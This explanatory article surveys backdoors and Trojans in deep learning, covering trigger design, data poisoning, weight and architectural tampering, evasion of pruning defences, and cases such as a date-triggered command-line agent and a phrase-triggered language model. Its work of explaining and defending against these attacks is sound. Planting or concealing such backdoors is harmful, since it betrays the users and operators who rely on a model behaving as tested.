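# Backdoors and Trojans in deep learning models

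## What a backdoored model is and why tests miss it

A backdoor, or Trojan, is hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately put into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. What the model does in response is called the payload. For example, a backdoored road-sign classifier may read thousands of signs correctly but mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign when it has a yellow sticker on it. In older computing, a backdoor is a secret way into a program and a Trojan horse is a program with a concealed second function, but in work on neural networks "backdoor" and "Trojan" mean the same thing.

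The risk arises because most people who use a model did not make it. Training a large network takes a lot of computing, so companies hire others to do it, or download a finished model and adapt it. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, observe that people often download a compressed, merged or further-trained version from a public hub rather than the original release. Users can run the model on test cases and count the mistakes, which finds most faults but is badly suited to finding a backdoor.

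### Two conditions

A neural network turns numbers into numbers. In an image classifier, the inputs are the brightnesses of pixels and the outputs are scores, one for each possible answer. The classifier picks the answer with the highest score. Layers of small units connect the inputs to the outputs. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the result on. During training, an algorithm goes through examples with known answers and adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the errors. Developers hold some examples back from training and test the model on those, because good results on familiar examples are weak evidence of how it will do on new ones.

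*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) simplifies the arrangement between a user and an outside trainer to one rule: the user accepts the model if its accuracy on held-out examples reaches an agreed level. A dishonest trainer therefore has to produce a model that reaches that level and also contains the backdoor.

Let f be the model that an honest trainer would have delivered, and g the backdoored one. Let τ be the trigger function, which takes an ordinary input x and returns the same input with the trigger added (the same photograph, say, with a sticker on the sign). Let t be the output that the attacker wants. Then g has to meet two conditions:

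On clean inputs: g(x) = f(x) for almost every x.

On triggered inputs: g(τ(x)) = t for almost every x.

Definitions in the literature vary a little. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) uses the correct answer in place of f(x) above. This changes the definition only for inputs that the honest model would get wrong, and it is closer to what a user can check, because a user seldom has an honest version of the model for comparison. Gu and colleagues also count attacks in which the trigger causes any wrong answer, rather than a particular t. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) allows the payload to be a whole second task. In one experiment, the main task is to count the faces in a photograph, and the trigger switches the model to recognising specific people.

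Each condition has its own measure:

Clean accuracy = clean test inputs that g answers correctly ÷ all clean test inputs.

Attack success rate = triggered test inputs on which g gives t ÷ all triggered test inputs.

A careful count of attack success excludes inputs whose correct answer was already t. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) notes that attackers in the research literature typically try to maximize the success rate while keeping clean accuracy high. A real attacker may not need such a high success rate. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) point out in *You Are the Trigger* that where a model's output can set off a bank transfer, one activation is enough, and a lower rate may even help the backdoor stay unnoticed.

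### A backdoor made of one unit

Take a classifier of black-and-white images in which every pixel is 0 (dark) or 1 (bright). One unit in the network adds up the four corner pixels, subtracts 3.5, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 if it is not:

u(x) = max(0, c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄ − 3.5)

A weight of 20 connects this unit to the score of the attacker's target class.

| Bright corners | Sum minus 3.5 | Output of the unit | Added to the target's score |
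|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 |

Suppose a picture of a seven scores 8 for "7" and 1 for "0", and "0" is the target. With up to three bright corners, the unit adds nothing and the answer is "7". If all four are bright, the unit adds 10 to the score for "0", raising it to 11, and the answer becomes "0". The clean condition holds exactly on every image without the trigger. The trigger works when the original scores are less than 10 apart. A picture that scored 13 for "7" and 1 for "0" would still be classified as a seven, but an attacker could change that by choosing a larger weight.

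Subtracting 3.5 turns the unit into a logical AND, which stays inactive unless all four parts of the pattern are present. Without the subtraction, each bright corner would raise the target's score by 20, and ordinary pictures with one or two bright corners would reveal the tampering.

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, build an AND of this kind in a single neuron (the usual name for a unit) and then extend the idea to trained networks. These have no unit set aside for a backdoor, but many of their units can be changed with little loss of accuracy. In one type of image network, Hong and colleagues could alter about 90% of the filters, one at a time, and lose less than 5% of accuracy. By changing weights directly, they reached attack success rates of at least 96% on four datasets and lost around three percentage points of accuracy.

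A silent unit is also hard to remove by training. Training changes a weight according to how much a small change in it would affect the error, and a unit that outputs 0 on every example has no effect on the error. Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a smaller set of data, therefore leaves the toy unit unchanged as long as the data contain no trigger. Hong and colleagues rely on this when they keep their altered neurons near zero on clean inputs.

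Zeng and colleagues created such units in language models by rewriting a few dormant neurons, which contribute almost nothing whatever the text. Each rewritten neuron produces part of the payload when the trigger appears. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model that works at a computer's command line, rewriting seven of more than 12,000 neurons made the payload appear in at least 98.8% of triggered test runs and in none of the clean ones. In the larger Qwen3.6-27B, with equally few examples used to fit the edit, the payload appeared in 51% of triggered runs, which is still serious if it has to run only once.

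The toy example leaves out the fact that real pixels come in shades of grey, which matters for defence. Four corners at a brightness of 0.9 sum to 3.6, so the unit outputs 0.1 and adds 2 to the target's score, enough to tip a close decision. Many patterns can therefore activate one backdoor, including some that are nothing like the one the attacker intended. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) searched for such alternative triggers in image classifiers in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. After defences had cut the planted trigger's success rate to chance, alternative triggers still succeeded more than 90% of the time. A defender who neutralises one trigger may therefore leave the backdoor largely usable.

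### Why testing fails

A behavioural test can expose the toy backdoor only if some test image has four bright corners. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) states the clean condition in a way that makes the chance of this easy to work out. The probability that the backdoored function and the original disagree on a randomly drawn ordinary input must be no more than some small number.

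Call that probability p, and suppose that they disagree exactly when the trigger is present. One random test input lacks the trigger with probability 1 − p. If the tester draws n inputs independently, all of them lack it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a million and n is 10,000, the tester has about a 99% chance of missing the trigger. With 100,000 tests the chance is still about 90%, and with a million it is about 37%. The tester needs about three million inputs for a 95% chance of meeting the trigger at least once.

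An attacker can easily choose a trigger that would appear by chance in only about one in a million images. If coin tosses decided whether each pixel was bright, four bright corners would appear in one image out of 16, which is far too often for the attacker's purposes. A given pattern of twenty pixels would appear in one out of 1,048,576.

Even if a test set contains the trigger, testers are unlikely to notice it. A model with 95% accuracy makes 500 mistakes on 10,000 test images. One triggered image would raise that to 501, lowering accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point, which is too little to prompt an investigation.

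The calculation overstates the chance of detection because it treats every test as a fresh draw and the trigger as something that turns up by accident. A held-out set is a fixed collection, so running it twice adds no new inputs. The attacker also picks the trigger with tests in mind. According to the documentation of TrojAI, a US government programme on detecting backdoored models, a trigger must be rare in normal operation, because a common one would go off on test sets and raise suspicion. If the trigger never occurs unless the attacker puts it there, then p = 0 in the test data, and the probability of missing it is 1 for every n.

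A tester could make up small, simple triggers and try them. But a black-and-white patch of four by four pixels has 65,536 possible patterns and, in an image of 28 by 28 pixels, 625 possible positions. That makes about 41 million combinations, without counting colour, larger patches or triggers that are not patches. The alternative triggers described by Abad and colleagues mean that the tester need not find the exact pattern, but they help only if the tester has a better guide than chance.

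### Where a backdoor can enter

**Training data.** Poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the model learns something its owner did not intend. To plant a backdoor, the attacker takes a portion P of the clean dataset D, adds the trigger to those examples and changes their labels to t. In the notation of Corallo and colleagues, the owner then trains in good faith on

D′ = (D without P) together with the pairs (τ(x), t) for every x in P.

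Ordinary training then teaches the model to link the trigger to t, because that is the easiest way to fit the labels on the poisoned examples. Because the model fits these examples, the training record looks normal. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) points out that such a model has low error on both the corrupted training set and clean test data, so neither figure reveals the backdoor. Someone who read through the data might notice stop signs labelled as speed limits. Clean-label attacks avoid this by leaving the correct labels in place, but they typically need more poisoned examples to work, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute.

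**The training procedure.** Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tampered with the code that computes the loss, the number that measures a model's errors during training, without altering the training data. Their code makes triggered copies of examples during training and adds the attacker's goal to the loss. The attacker never needs to see the data or the finished model. They found that the automatic tests of the loss computation in three of the most popular machine learning repositories checked the shape of the loss but not its value.

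Anyone who can write to the model file can add a backdoor by editing the weights directly, without training, as Hong and colleagues did. The possible attackers they list are a hired trainer, a stranger who re-uploads an altered copy of a published model, and an employee of the company that owns the model.

**The architecture** is the plan of the network: which units exist and how they connect. In the toy example, the attacker would write the rule about the four corners into the plan instead of storing it in adjustable weights. An owner can remove a backdoor in the weights by discarding them and retraining from scratch, but *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) showed that a backdoor in the plan survives this, even when the new training uses a completely different dataset. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan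 Turing Institute, cites an experiment that compared the two kinds. After a full reset of the weights and clean retraining, the architectural backdoor still had an attack success rate of 96.2%, while the rate for a backdoor of the usual kind had fallen below 2%.

### Kinds of trigger

The early work used small marks on images. Almost anything that a model can pick up from its input will serve:

- **A patch.** Gu and colleagues used a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign.
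- **A phrase.** Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, give the example of a language model that offers harmful first-aid advice when the prompt contains the line "Country: Singapore".
- **A topic.** Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a model to rate every review that mentions a certain name as positive.
- **A date.** Zeng and colleagues describe an agent that passes every evaluation and hands over its user's machine once 2027-01-01 shows up in the terminal.
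- **A speaker.** Krčo and colleagues backdoored speech-recognition models so that one person's voice is the trigger, whatever that person says. With two minutes of genuine recordings for training, filled out with cloned speech, the attack worked on 90.2% of new clips of the target's voice in one model and misfired on 1.7% of clips from other speakers.
- **A sequence of events.** Krčo and colleagues also cite work in which the trigger consists of several short strings scattered over a conversation, none of them sufficient alone.

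These examples differ in whether someone has to add the trigger to the input. Somebody has to stick the note on the sign, but the date arrives by itself, and the speaker sets off the backdoor by talking. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the data at the time of use. That description fits the Post-it note but fits the review and the voice poorly, because in those cases the attacker needs no access after the model has shipped. Guarding inputs against tampering therefore doesn't protect against a trigger that is a normal part of the input.

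### Neighbouring attacks

Backdoors are easy to confuse with several other ways of making a model misbehave.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often invisibly, so that a clean model gets it wrong. Gu and colleagues call such inputs bugs in non-malicious models. The attacker has to search for a weakness that training happened to leave, whereas a backdoor attacker chooses the trigger and builds in the weakness, which requires access to the model, its data or its code beforehand. The two can look alike from outside. Abad and colleagues found some of their alternative triggers with a standard method for making adversarial examples, and had to examine the network's internal activity to argue that these inputs activated the backdoor. Clean models can also learn trigger-like shortcuts from their data, known as natural Trojans, but these are not backdoors under the definition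 above because no attacker planted them.

Poisoning that simply makes a model worse is much older than backdoors. In the 2000s, researchers showed that spam stuffed with words from legitimate mail would lead a spam filter to block the wrong messages. NIST notes that monitoring standard performance metrics usually detects this kind of attack, because performance drops sharply. Backdoor attacks are designed to meet the clean condition so that they avoid this drop.

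People are most likely to confuse a language model backdoor with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page or an email. Prompt injection leaves the weights unaltered. The hostile content is in the input, and Zeng and colleagues observe that a defender who controls that input can at least try to filter it out. A backdoor in the weights is harder to catch this way because it can respond to text that contains no instruction, such as the date "2027-01-01".

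A model file can also carry ordinary malware, which is program code that runs when somebody opens the file. Childress and colleagues mention malicious models of this kind on the public hub Hugging Face in February 2024. Security software can look for this code as it would in any download. A backdoor in the weights, by contrast, consists of numbers among millions or billions of others. It acts through the model's normal operation and adds no code. Architectural backdoors are more like malware in this respect, since a scanner can inspect a network's design for unusual branches. One commercial scanner has flagged public models for such branches, but when Childress and colleagues wrote in 2025, no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger them.

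Geigel (2013), at the Polytechnic University of Puerto Rico, built the first known Trojan in a neural network. It used a compromised dataset and modified code to store a malicious program in the network's weights alongside its proper task. A specific input then caused the system to treat the stored data as that program. The idea drew wider attention in 2017, as networks grew too expensive for many users to train. *Neural Trojans* (2017) considered a system designer who gets a trained network from somebody else. In the same year, Chen and colleagues blended a faint trigger into training images, and Gu and colleagues published *BadNets*. Both attacks made the model itself give a wrong answer, without a hidden program.

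## A traffic-sign classifier that misreads marked stop signs

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg of New York University wrote their 2017 study, *BadNets*, in response to the practice of paying others to train networks. To illustrate the demand for rented computing, they note that the hourly price of one Amazon machine with 16 graphics processors reached its ceiling of $144 two days before a major conference deadline that year.

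In this scenario, a customer sends a trainer the training data and an exact plan of the network, including the number and size of its layers. The trainer sends back the weights, and the customer checks the trained network's accuracy on examples the trainer has never seen. The required accuracy might come from a contract, from experience or from a simpler model the customer trained in-house.

A dishonest trainer can add training examples, change the training settings or even set weights by hand, but cannot alter the network's architecture without the customer noticing. The trainer therefore has to make the customer's network both classify signs and detect the trigger, rather than attach a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first.

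### Handwritten digits

The first experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. A network trained without the backdoor classified 99.5% of them correctly. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. Gu and colleagues checked that this corner was dark in every clean image, so none of those images could set off the backdoor.

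The researchers left the clean images in the training set and added marked copies of some of them with false labels. For example, the set might contain a picture of a seven labelled "7" and a copy with a bright corner, labelled "0". Because the two pictures differ only in the corner, the network can fit both labels only if the corner changes its output. It might memorise a single such pair, but with many pairs in many people's handwriting, it is easier to learn a general rule that a seven with a bright corner should be labelled "0". The network learns this rule in the same way it learns to read digits, and the attacker doesn't need to know which units will implement it.

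Gu and colleagues tested all 90 ways of turning one digit into another with the single-pixel trigger. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and fell slightly in some networks. The networks gave triggered digits the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time.

In a more demanding version, the trigger made the network label every digit as the next one up, so the network had to recognise the digit correctly before giving the wrong answer. Its error on clean digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the network without the backdoor. On triggered digits, it failed to give the next digit up 0.56% of the time. The attack worked when marked copies made up 10% of the training images, the smallest share in the reported comparison. Larger shares made the trigger more reliable but raised the error on clean digits.

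### Stop signs

The road-sign system first found signs in photographs from a car-mounted camera, then classified them. Gu and colleagues trained it on 8,612 American images with three classes of sign: stop, speed limit and warning. They made three separate backdoored networks, one triggered by a yellow square, one by a picture of a bomb and one by a picture of a flower. Each trigger was about the size of a Post-it note and sat near the bottom of the sign. For training, they digitally pasted the trigger into the photographs and labelled the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs.

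| Accuracy on clean signs (%) | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Speed limit | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Warning | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Reported average | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| **Marked stop signs read as speed limits (%)** | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

Gu and colleagues call the backdoored networks' average accuracies comparable to the honest network's and conclude that the backdoored networks would pass validation. In the yellow-square network, the average fell by only 0.7 points, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 5.4 points. In the bomb network, accuracy on those signs fell by 12 points. The reported averages are also higher than the plain mean of the three classes in every column, probably because they are taken over images and the set has fewer speed-limit signs. With each class weighted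 equally, the average would be 89.7% for the honest network and 88.0% for the yellow-square network.

The accuracy loss fell on the class the attacker had chosen as the target. According to *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, by another group, reported the same tendency and proposed using it to detect backdoors. A customer could therefore set a minimum accuracy for each class instead of one for the average. A minimum of, say, 80% on every class would have caught the bomb network. Low accuracy on one class is weak evidence of tampering, though, because networks without backdoors also do better on some classes than others. In the digit experiment, there was almost no accuracy loss to detect.

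To test the attack outside the dataset, Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. That figure is the network's own score for its answer in one photograph, so it doesn't measure how often the attack would work from a moving car, in rain or at night. *FIGhost* (2025), a study of fluorescent ink on road signs, lists stickers, traffic cones and laser points among the physical triggers in earlier work, and notes that environmental conditions easily disrupt triggers designed for digital images.

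A sticker might confuse any network by covering part of the sign, so a further experiment compared a backdoored network with a network without the backdoor. The backdoor made the network give a random wrong answer for any type of sign marked with the yellow square. Without the backdoor, accuracy fell from 90.0% on clean signs to 82.0% on marked ones, so the sticker itself caused some errors. With the backdoor, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 1.3%.

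### Neurons that respond only to the trigger

Gu and colleagues then looked for the backdoor inside the networks. These networks have convolutional layers, which pick out shapes and textures, followed by fully connected layers, which use those features to choose a class. In the digit networks, some filters in the first convolutional layer were dedicated to detecting the bright pixels. The road-sign network had no such filters in its early layers. Gu and colleagues suggest that it may detect the trigger over several layers because signs appear at many sizes and angles.

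Averaging each neuron's output over clean images and over triggered ones revealed three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was present. The trigger left the other neurons' activity unchanged. Training had thus produced a detector similar to the hand-built corner detector in the previous section.

These neurons matter when somebody reuses the network. In transfer learning, a user takes a network trained for one task and retrains part of it for another, which needs less data and computing than training from scratch. Gu and colleagues considered a user who downloads the backdoored American network to classify Swedish signs into five classes. The user keeps the convolutional layers and trains new fully connected layers on clean Swedish images.

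The resulting network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs and 61.6% of marked ones. A network made the same way from the American network without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The trigger therefore lowered accuracy by 13.3 points in the backdoored network and by 2.5 points in the other. Because the backdoored network scored higher on clean signs, a user who compared the two on those signs would have picked it.

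The backdoor survived in a weaker form, since the network still read most marked signs correctly. Gu and colleagues confirmed that the trigger neurons still responded to marked Swedish signs, but the user had discarded the layers that turned this response into a wrong answer. The new layers were also connected to those neurons, but because the neurons are inactive on clean signs, retraining probably left these connections near their random starting values. A marked sign would then disturb the scores without pushing them towards the attacker's chosen answer.

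The attacker can increase the disturbance by amplifying the trigger neurons before publishing the network. With a twentyfold increase, accuracy on marked Swedish signs fell to 45.1%, about 25 points below the honest network, which is the 25% drop reported in the study's abstract. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%, so the stronger attack was easier to notice.

This attack only affects people who download the altered file. In the 2019 journal version of the study, Gu and colleagues examined two popular sources of models. Publishers can list a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, so that users can check whether the file has changed. Of 27 model pages linked from the Caffe Model Zoo, 20 listed no hash. One popular model had a hash that didn't match its file, and none of the 25 comments on its page mentioned this. The Keras library listed hashes, but a bug stopped its download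 function from checking them. When Gu and colleagues replaced a hash with zeros, Keras loaded the model anyway. They recommended digital signatures, which would let users confirm who published a model. Signatures and hashes protect against someone who swaps the file, but not against a publisher who planted the backdoor.

### Fine-pruning

Defenders could also try to remove the trigger neurons. In 2018, Kang Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, all at New York University, tested a defence called pruning, which doesn't require knowing the trigger. The defender runs clean examples through the network and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. The defender then deletes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and stops when accuracy on clean examples drops too far. Engineers already used pruning to reduce the computation that networks need.

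Liu and colleagues tested pruning on three backdoored systems. One recognised faces and was triggered by a pair of sunglasses, one recognised spoken digits and was triggered by a noise pattern, and one recognised road signs, like the system in *BadNets*. The first neurons pruned were inactive on all inputs, so removing them changed nothing. Removing the trigger neurons next sharply reduced attack success. When pruning stopped, after clean accuracy had dropped by more than four percentage points, attack success had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for road signs.

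They then showed how an attacker who expects pruning can evade it. The attacker trains the network so that the same neurons handle both clean and triggered inputs, and keeps the idle neurons as decoys. Pruning removes the decoys first and leaves the backdoor intact. Reducing attack success on speech to 13% now lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% before.

Fine-tuning on clean data can change neurons that clean inputs activate, including those that this more careful attacker uses, but it doesn't change trigger neurons that clean inputs leave inactive. Fine-pruning therefore prunes the network first and then fine-tunes what remains.

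| Attack success rate (%) | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Speech | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
| Road signs | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |
| Faces, attacker expects pruning | 99.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Speech, attacker expects pruning | 78.0 | 52.0 | 0 |
| Road signs, attacker expects pruning | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 |

Fine-pruning never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 points, and it raised clean accuracy for road signs. Fine-tuning took minutes, while training a large network from scratch could take days.

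The road-sign figures look worse partly because any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker. Liu and colleagues defined the success rate for road signs as the proportion of accuracy on clean signs that was lost when the trigger was added. At a rate of 28.8%, the repaired network still classified about 62% of marked signs correctly, compared with 87% of clean ones. By the same formula, the backdoor-free network in *BadNets* would score about 9%, because the sticker alone caused some mistakes. The repair therefore removed most of the backdoor's effect on road signs, but the trigger still caused considerably more errors than a sticker normally would.

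Liu and colleagues did not guarantee that the defence would hold. An attacker might find weights that fine-tuning changes only slightly, without removing the backdoor. The researchers also tested only convolutional networks, and using the defence requires clean data and the skill to train a network.

Later attacks have exposed these limits. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) describes a backdoor that is spread across the network, so there is no small group of idle neurons to delete. The backdoor kept working almost perfectly until the defender had pruned nearly all of the 512 filters, and by then clean accuracy had collapsed too. *CatBack* (2025) tested fine-pruning on models for tabular data. In one type of model, the defence removed the backdoor from two-class tasks with fewer examples, but it failed on a large dataset even after pruning 90% of the neurons in the targeted layers.

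Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that fine-pruning was the third most popular method for comparison. More than 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, both collections of small images. The review's own experiments did not include fine-pruning, but they give reason to doubt results from small images. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, all but one of the defences tested either left the backdoor working or ruined accuracy on clean images.

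### Backdoors that adaptation switches on

In the Swedish experiment, the backdoor weakened when a user adapted the model. Two studies from 2026 describe backdoors that stay inactive until a user adapts the model.

Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *BadBone*, studied visual prompt learning, a form of adaptation that needs little compute. The user leaves the downloaded network unchanged and trains a border of pixels that, when placed around every image, steers the network towards a new task. Before adaptation, triggered images produced the attacker's answer 0.10% of the time, the same rate as in a clean model. After adaptation, they did so between 96.9% and 99.2% of the time on three tasks in ResNet50, a widely used network.

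The attack requires the attacker to have a fair idea of the user's task and images, and the user to follow the provider's scheme for matching the network's old classes to the new ones. When Yang and colleagues prepared the backdoor with photographs of faces and the user's task was to recognise animals and vehicles, the trigger still worked 79% of the time, but accuracy on clean images was 11.5%, little better than guessing among ten classes. The backdoor also lowered ResNet50's accuracy on its original task from 76.2% to about 72%, a drop that someone who knew the public model's usual score could notice. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes the work as a laboratory demonstration and reports that security researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems.

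In *Dormant Backdoor*, a 2026 conference paper, Li, Wang and colleagues described an attack that doesn't require knowing the user's task. They prepared an image model using general photographs, then fine-tuned it on five other collections, including pets, flowers and food. Attack success was below 1% before fine-tuning and above 99% afterwards. It stayed above 94% when they varied the method and settings of fine-tuning on one of the collections. Older, *BadNets*-style backdoors worked before fine-tuning, which weakened them but did not reliably remove them. Their success fell to 4.5% on one collection but only to 63.6% on another.

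The new backdoor evaded all seven defences that Li and colleagues tried. They attribute this to timing, because the defences look for a backdoor that already works and this one starts working only after the user fine-tunes the model. Scanning the model again after adaptation is therefore a sensible precaution, but the *BadBone* results suggest that it may not be enough. Yang and colleagues ran three detection tools on adapted models, in which the backdoor was active. Two of the tools, including one that tries to reconstruct the trigger, classified all six backdoored models as clean. The third reliably caught the two models built on one type of network but mostly missed the other four. They also tried two methods for removing the backdoor from a single model. One worked but cut accuracy on the user's task from 77.5% to 52.1%, and the other left the backdoor in place and cut accuracy to 13.9%.

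## A face recognition system that admits the wrong person

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, give the example of a face recognition system that controls who can enter a building. An attacker has planted a backdoor triggered by a specific item of jewellery. The system admits employees and turns strangers away as usual, but it also admits the attacker whenever they wear the jewellery.

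### How the door decides

A face recognition system first uses one network to find the face in the camera's picture. Software then turns and crops the picture to put the eyes in a standard position. A second network runs a liveness check to judge whether the camera is facing a living person or a photograph or screen. A third network, the feature extractor, converts the face into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training adjusts this network until different pictures of the same person give similar embeddings and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones.

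When an employee enrols, the system stores the employee's embedding, e. When somebody comes to the door, it computes a new embedding, v, and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

s(v, e) = (v · e) ÷ (|v| × |e|)

The result is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 for unrelated faces. The door opens if s is at least some threshold θ. A higher threshold keeps out more strangers but also turns away more employees. In verification, the visitor first claims an identity, perhaps with a card, and the system compares the face with the embedding stored for that identity. In identification, the system compares the face with the embeddings of everyone enrolled.

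Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show what a backdoor changes. Suppose an employee's stored embedding is (1, 0), a stranger's is (0.6, 0.8) and the threshold is 0.7. The similarity is 0.6, so the door stays shut. If the stranger wears the trigger and the backdoored extractor now produces (0.96, 0.28), the similarity rises to 0.96 and the door opens. The backdoor doesn't change the stored embedding, the similarity formula or the threshold, so inspecting them won't reveal it. Raising the threshold to 0.9 wouldn't keep the stranger out.

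Suppose the building's owner tests the door with a million attempts by people who have no right to enter, and the door admits ten. The false acceptance rate is one in 100,000. That figure is correct for faces without the trigger, and the backdoor doesn't change it. But if the backdoor works 98% of the time, someone wearing the trigger is 98,000 times as likely to get in as an ordinary stranger.

If a share q of the unauthorised visitors wear the trigger, the overall rate is

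(1 − q) × 0.00001 + q × 0.98

If one of the million attempts is made by someone wearing the trigger, the expected number of wrong admissions rises from 10 to about 11. Chance alone would typically move the count by about three in either direction, so the increase would give the auditor no reason for suspicion. The audited rate measures the risk from a randomly chosen stranger, not from an attacker who knows the trigger.

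### Glasses as a trigger

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, tested how little an attacker needs to plant such a backdoor. Their attacker doesn't know the network's design, its weights or the rest of the training data, and can only slip a few labelled pictures into the training set. They imagined an insider on the team that collects pictures for a company's face recognition badges.

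The training set contained about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, taken from YouTube videos. The network assigned a probability to each known person, and Chen and colleagues counted an answer only if its probability exceeded 0.85. In the simplest attack, they added to the training set five slightly noisy copies of one person's photograph, labelled with somebody else's name. In all ten repetitions, the trained network gave the false name to that photograph and to every new noisy copy tested.

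That attack works for one face. To make a backdoor that anyone could use, Chen and colleagues digitally added the same pair of glasses to 57 photographs of various people and labelled them all with the target's name. The trained network identified about 90% of faces with those glasses as the target, while other glasses never had this effect. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs stayed between 97.5% and 98%, compared with 97.83% for a network trained without the poisoned images.

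The attacker could also make the glasses faint in the training images and wear them at full strength later. With purple sunglasses at 20% opacity, 57 images were still enough for a success rate above 90%. Thin black frames needed about ten times as many, possibly because they cover less of the face.

The 57 poisoned images are less than 0.01% of the training set, but they would make up roughly a tenth of a typical target's pictures, since the set averages about 470 images per person. They also show other people's faces, which someone looking through those pictures might well notice, even if the glasses were faint. Automatic checks were less useful. When Chen and colleagues discarded the 5% of images that differed most from the average, they removed none of the poisoned ones. Counting the images under each name didn't help because the numbers already varied widely.

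For a physical test, the researchers photographed each of five friends from five angles, in real sunglasses and in real reading glasses. They tested the backdoor on one friend at a time, after training the network on pictures of the other four and some digitally edited images. With 40 poisoned images, the sunglasses worked in every photograph of two of the friends. For the other three, the sunglasses still failed in some photographs even with 200 poisoned images. The reading glasses were less reliable, but with 80 poisoned images they worked in at least one of the five photographs of each person. These are rough estimates because there were only five photographs of each person in each pair of glasses.

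*Trembling triggers* (2020) explains why such tests matter. Researchers had evaluated attacks on face recognition with identical triggers in training and in use, but the danger in practice depends on how much variation a backdoor tolerates. Real glasses sit at different angles, in different light and on different faces.

### Seven objects on ten faces

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, ran a larger physical test. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors. The volunteers wore no trigger in 535 of the photographs and one of seven trigger objects in the other 2,670. The researchers then adapted three face recognition networks to recognise the volunteers, using training data in which a quarter of the photographs were poisoned. Each volunteer served as the target in turn.

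| Attack success rate, with clean accuracy in brackets (%) | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100 (98) | 96 (90) | 98 (90) |
| Sunglasses | 100 (100) | 94 (99) | 100 (100) |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99 (99) | 95 (92) | 99 (90) |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99 (99) | 95 (93) | 99 (90) |
| White tape | 98 (98) | 81 (94) | 95 (97) |
| Bandana | 98 (100) | 98 (94) | 99 (100) |
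| Clip-on earrings | 69 (92) | 85 (63) | 58 (89) |

Networks without a backdoor had a clean accuracy of 99% or 100%. They classified 10% of the photographs as the target, presumably because a tenth of them did show the target.

Wenger and colleagues conclude that six of the seven objects work as triggers with a negligible effect on clean accuracy. This is true of VGG16, but the dots and tattoos lowered the clean accuracy of the other two networks by 7 to 10 points. A customer who knew that a clean network got nearly every face right would probably notice the drop. In all three networks, sunglasses had a high success rate and caused almost no loss of clean accuracy.

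The earrings failed because of where people wear them. Heat maps of the regions that influenced the network's answers showed that it relied on the middle of the face, even when it had a backdoor. When the researchers digitally moved the earrings onto the face, the attack's success rate in VGG16 rose from 69% to 99%. When they moved sunglasses off the face, the rate fell from 99% to 81%. The attacker in the building example would therefore have to choose the jewellery carefully. If the system crops each picture tightly to the face, a ring or a necklace won't reach the extractor.

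A quarter of the training data was only about 143 poisoned photographs, because Wenger and colleagues trained on 428 clean ones (80% of the 535). That is a far larger share than Chen and colleagues used, but the count is in the same range as the numbers they needed for real glasses.

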